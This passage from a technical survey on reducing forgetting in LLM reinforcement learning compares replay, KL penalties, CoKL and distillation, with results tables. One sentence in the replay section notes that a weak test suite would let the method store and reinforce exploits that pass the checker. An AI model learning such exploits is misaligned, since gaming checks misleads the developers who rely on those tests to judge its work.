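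To find the cause, researchers saved the successful responses from several GRPO runs and trained new models to imitate them, once in their original order and once shuffled. A 3-billion-parameter model had a 51.9% chance of solving a maths question within 64 tries when trained in the original order, and a 59.4% chance when trained in the shuffled order. Shuffling improved this measure in five of six settings. A policy that generates its own training data changes that data as it learns, which can cause forgetting even when the reward has no flaws.

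A KL penalty only partly solves this problem. It preserved most solutions to coding problems, nearly all of which the original model could already solve in 64 tries. Shen and colleagues found more forgetting with the penalty than with replay (described below) on maths, where the original model had more left to learn. The penalty pulls the policy towards the original model, so it does not protect solutions the policy learned partway through training. It also did not reliably prevent collapse at high learning rates.

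### Replaying earlier answers

Replay means mixing old material into new training. Shen and colleagues stored the policy's successful responses and kept training it to imitate some of them, favoring answers to questions it rarely solved. They gave this imitation term a tenth of the weight of the GRPO objective.

| Model and task | Accuracy, no replay | Accuracy, replay | Solved in 64 tries, no replay | Solved in 64 tries, replay |
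|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 34.4% | 41.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 19.7% | 19.9% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | 60.5% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, letter-for-digit puzzles | 31.8% | 58.6% | 31.8% | 59.4% |

Training on the puzzles without replay largely stalled within 150 steps because the model stopped finding solutions to learn from. On maths, the 8-billion-parameter model's peak gain was slightly smaller with replay, but it lost only 4.5 points afterwards.

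This kind of replay requires storage and a second batch of text in each update, but no reference model or extra sampling. However, it saves whatever the checker accepts, so with a weak test suite it would store exploits along with legitimate solutions and keep the policy from unlearning the exploits.

Protecting a model's other skills requires training it on material from outside the task. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes one mixture for fine-tuning an open model, Nemotron 3 Super. The developers combined part of its original post-training data with new responses sampled from the model itself on chat and instruction-following prompts. Sampled responses are useful when the original data isn't public, and developers can choose prompts for the skills they want to keep. With a fixed mixture, developers still have to decide how much weight to give each skill. *Beyond Reasoning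 Gains* proposes adjusting the weights during training, and reports that this preserved general skills and improved reasoning in two models that take images and text.

### Penalties on prompts from outside the task

Developers can also compute a KL penalty on prompts that represent the skill they want to keep. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tests this with CoKL, a method that penalises changes only among correct responses. The team trained Qwen models first on maths and then on general chat with a reward model, using maths prompts to protect the earlier skill.

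The results are on a relative scale. The maths score is set to 100 before chat training and 0 after chat training with no penalty. The chat score is set to 0 and 100 at the same two points.

| Protection | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse KL | 68 | 85 | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
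| Forward KL | 71 | 93 | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| Imitating the earlier model's correct answers | 74 | 95 | 73 | 98 | 43 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 101 | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

The reverse KL penalty, the standard kind in RLHF, was the least reliable of these four protections. On one maths benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model lost nearly eight times as many points with it as with no penalty. The relative scale exaggerates these losses when the unpenalised model has lost little, so the −340 doesn't necessarily mean the model scored very badly. The forward penalty did much better on the two larger models, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL(ref‖π) is the better predictor of forgetting.

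Imitating the earlier model's correct answers, a basic form of distillation, did almost as well as CoKL. Imitation is also one of the two terms in CoKL's loss. When the team removed that term for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the maths score fell from 75 to 4. The other term, a more elaborate penalty, raised the chat score by about 3 points. Most of the protection therefore came from imitation, while the penalty mainly reduced interference with the new task.

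CoKL needs more sampling than plain imitation because the current policy must also generate answers to the maths prompts during training. The team used 8 of these prompts per batch to limit this extra sampling, although 16 preserved maths skills noticeably better. They tried three penalty strengths and chose β = 1, because β = 0.1 protected maths poorly and β = 10 limited gains in chat.

A KL penalty can also reduce the damage that imitation does to other skills, which is greater than the damage from reinforcement learning. Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to their imitation runs on two of the models.

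| β in imitation training | Average change in behaviour (points) | Clearly changed measures, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

A KL penalty with a weight (β) of 0.05 hardly helped, and even at 0.5 the penalised runs preserved behaviour less well than GRPO. The penalty also undid beneficial changes, because it pulls the model back towards the original even where the original was worse. Comparing full probability distributions at each token used so much memory that the number of examples per processor had to be cut from four to one.

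### Distillation and later preference training

Chen and colleagues found a less compute-intensive way to reduce forgetting from imitation. They had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass over the data and trained it on the correct ones. This matched or exceeded the accuracy of imitating a larger model, with little or no forgetting. Using answers only from the original model wasn't enough. Training a fresh model on the answers from a GRPO run also worked, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

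DeepSeek-V4's distillation from separate specialists, described earlier, applies a similar idea on a large scale. No specialist's training can overwrite another's skills, but the method requires a separate reinforcement learning run for each specialist and more computation to score the final model's responses with all of them.

Later preference training can restore skills that a reward model measures. In DeepSeek-R1's last stage, the instruction-following score rose from 78% to 83% and the maths scores also rose, but that stage still included rule-based rewards for reasoning. The CoKL experiment trained on chat alone, and without protection all three models became worse at maths. A developer who adds preference training to repair one skill therefore needs to keep training on some of the earlier tasks.
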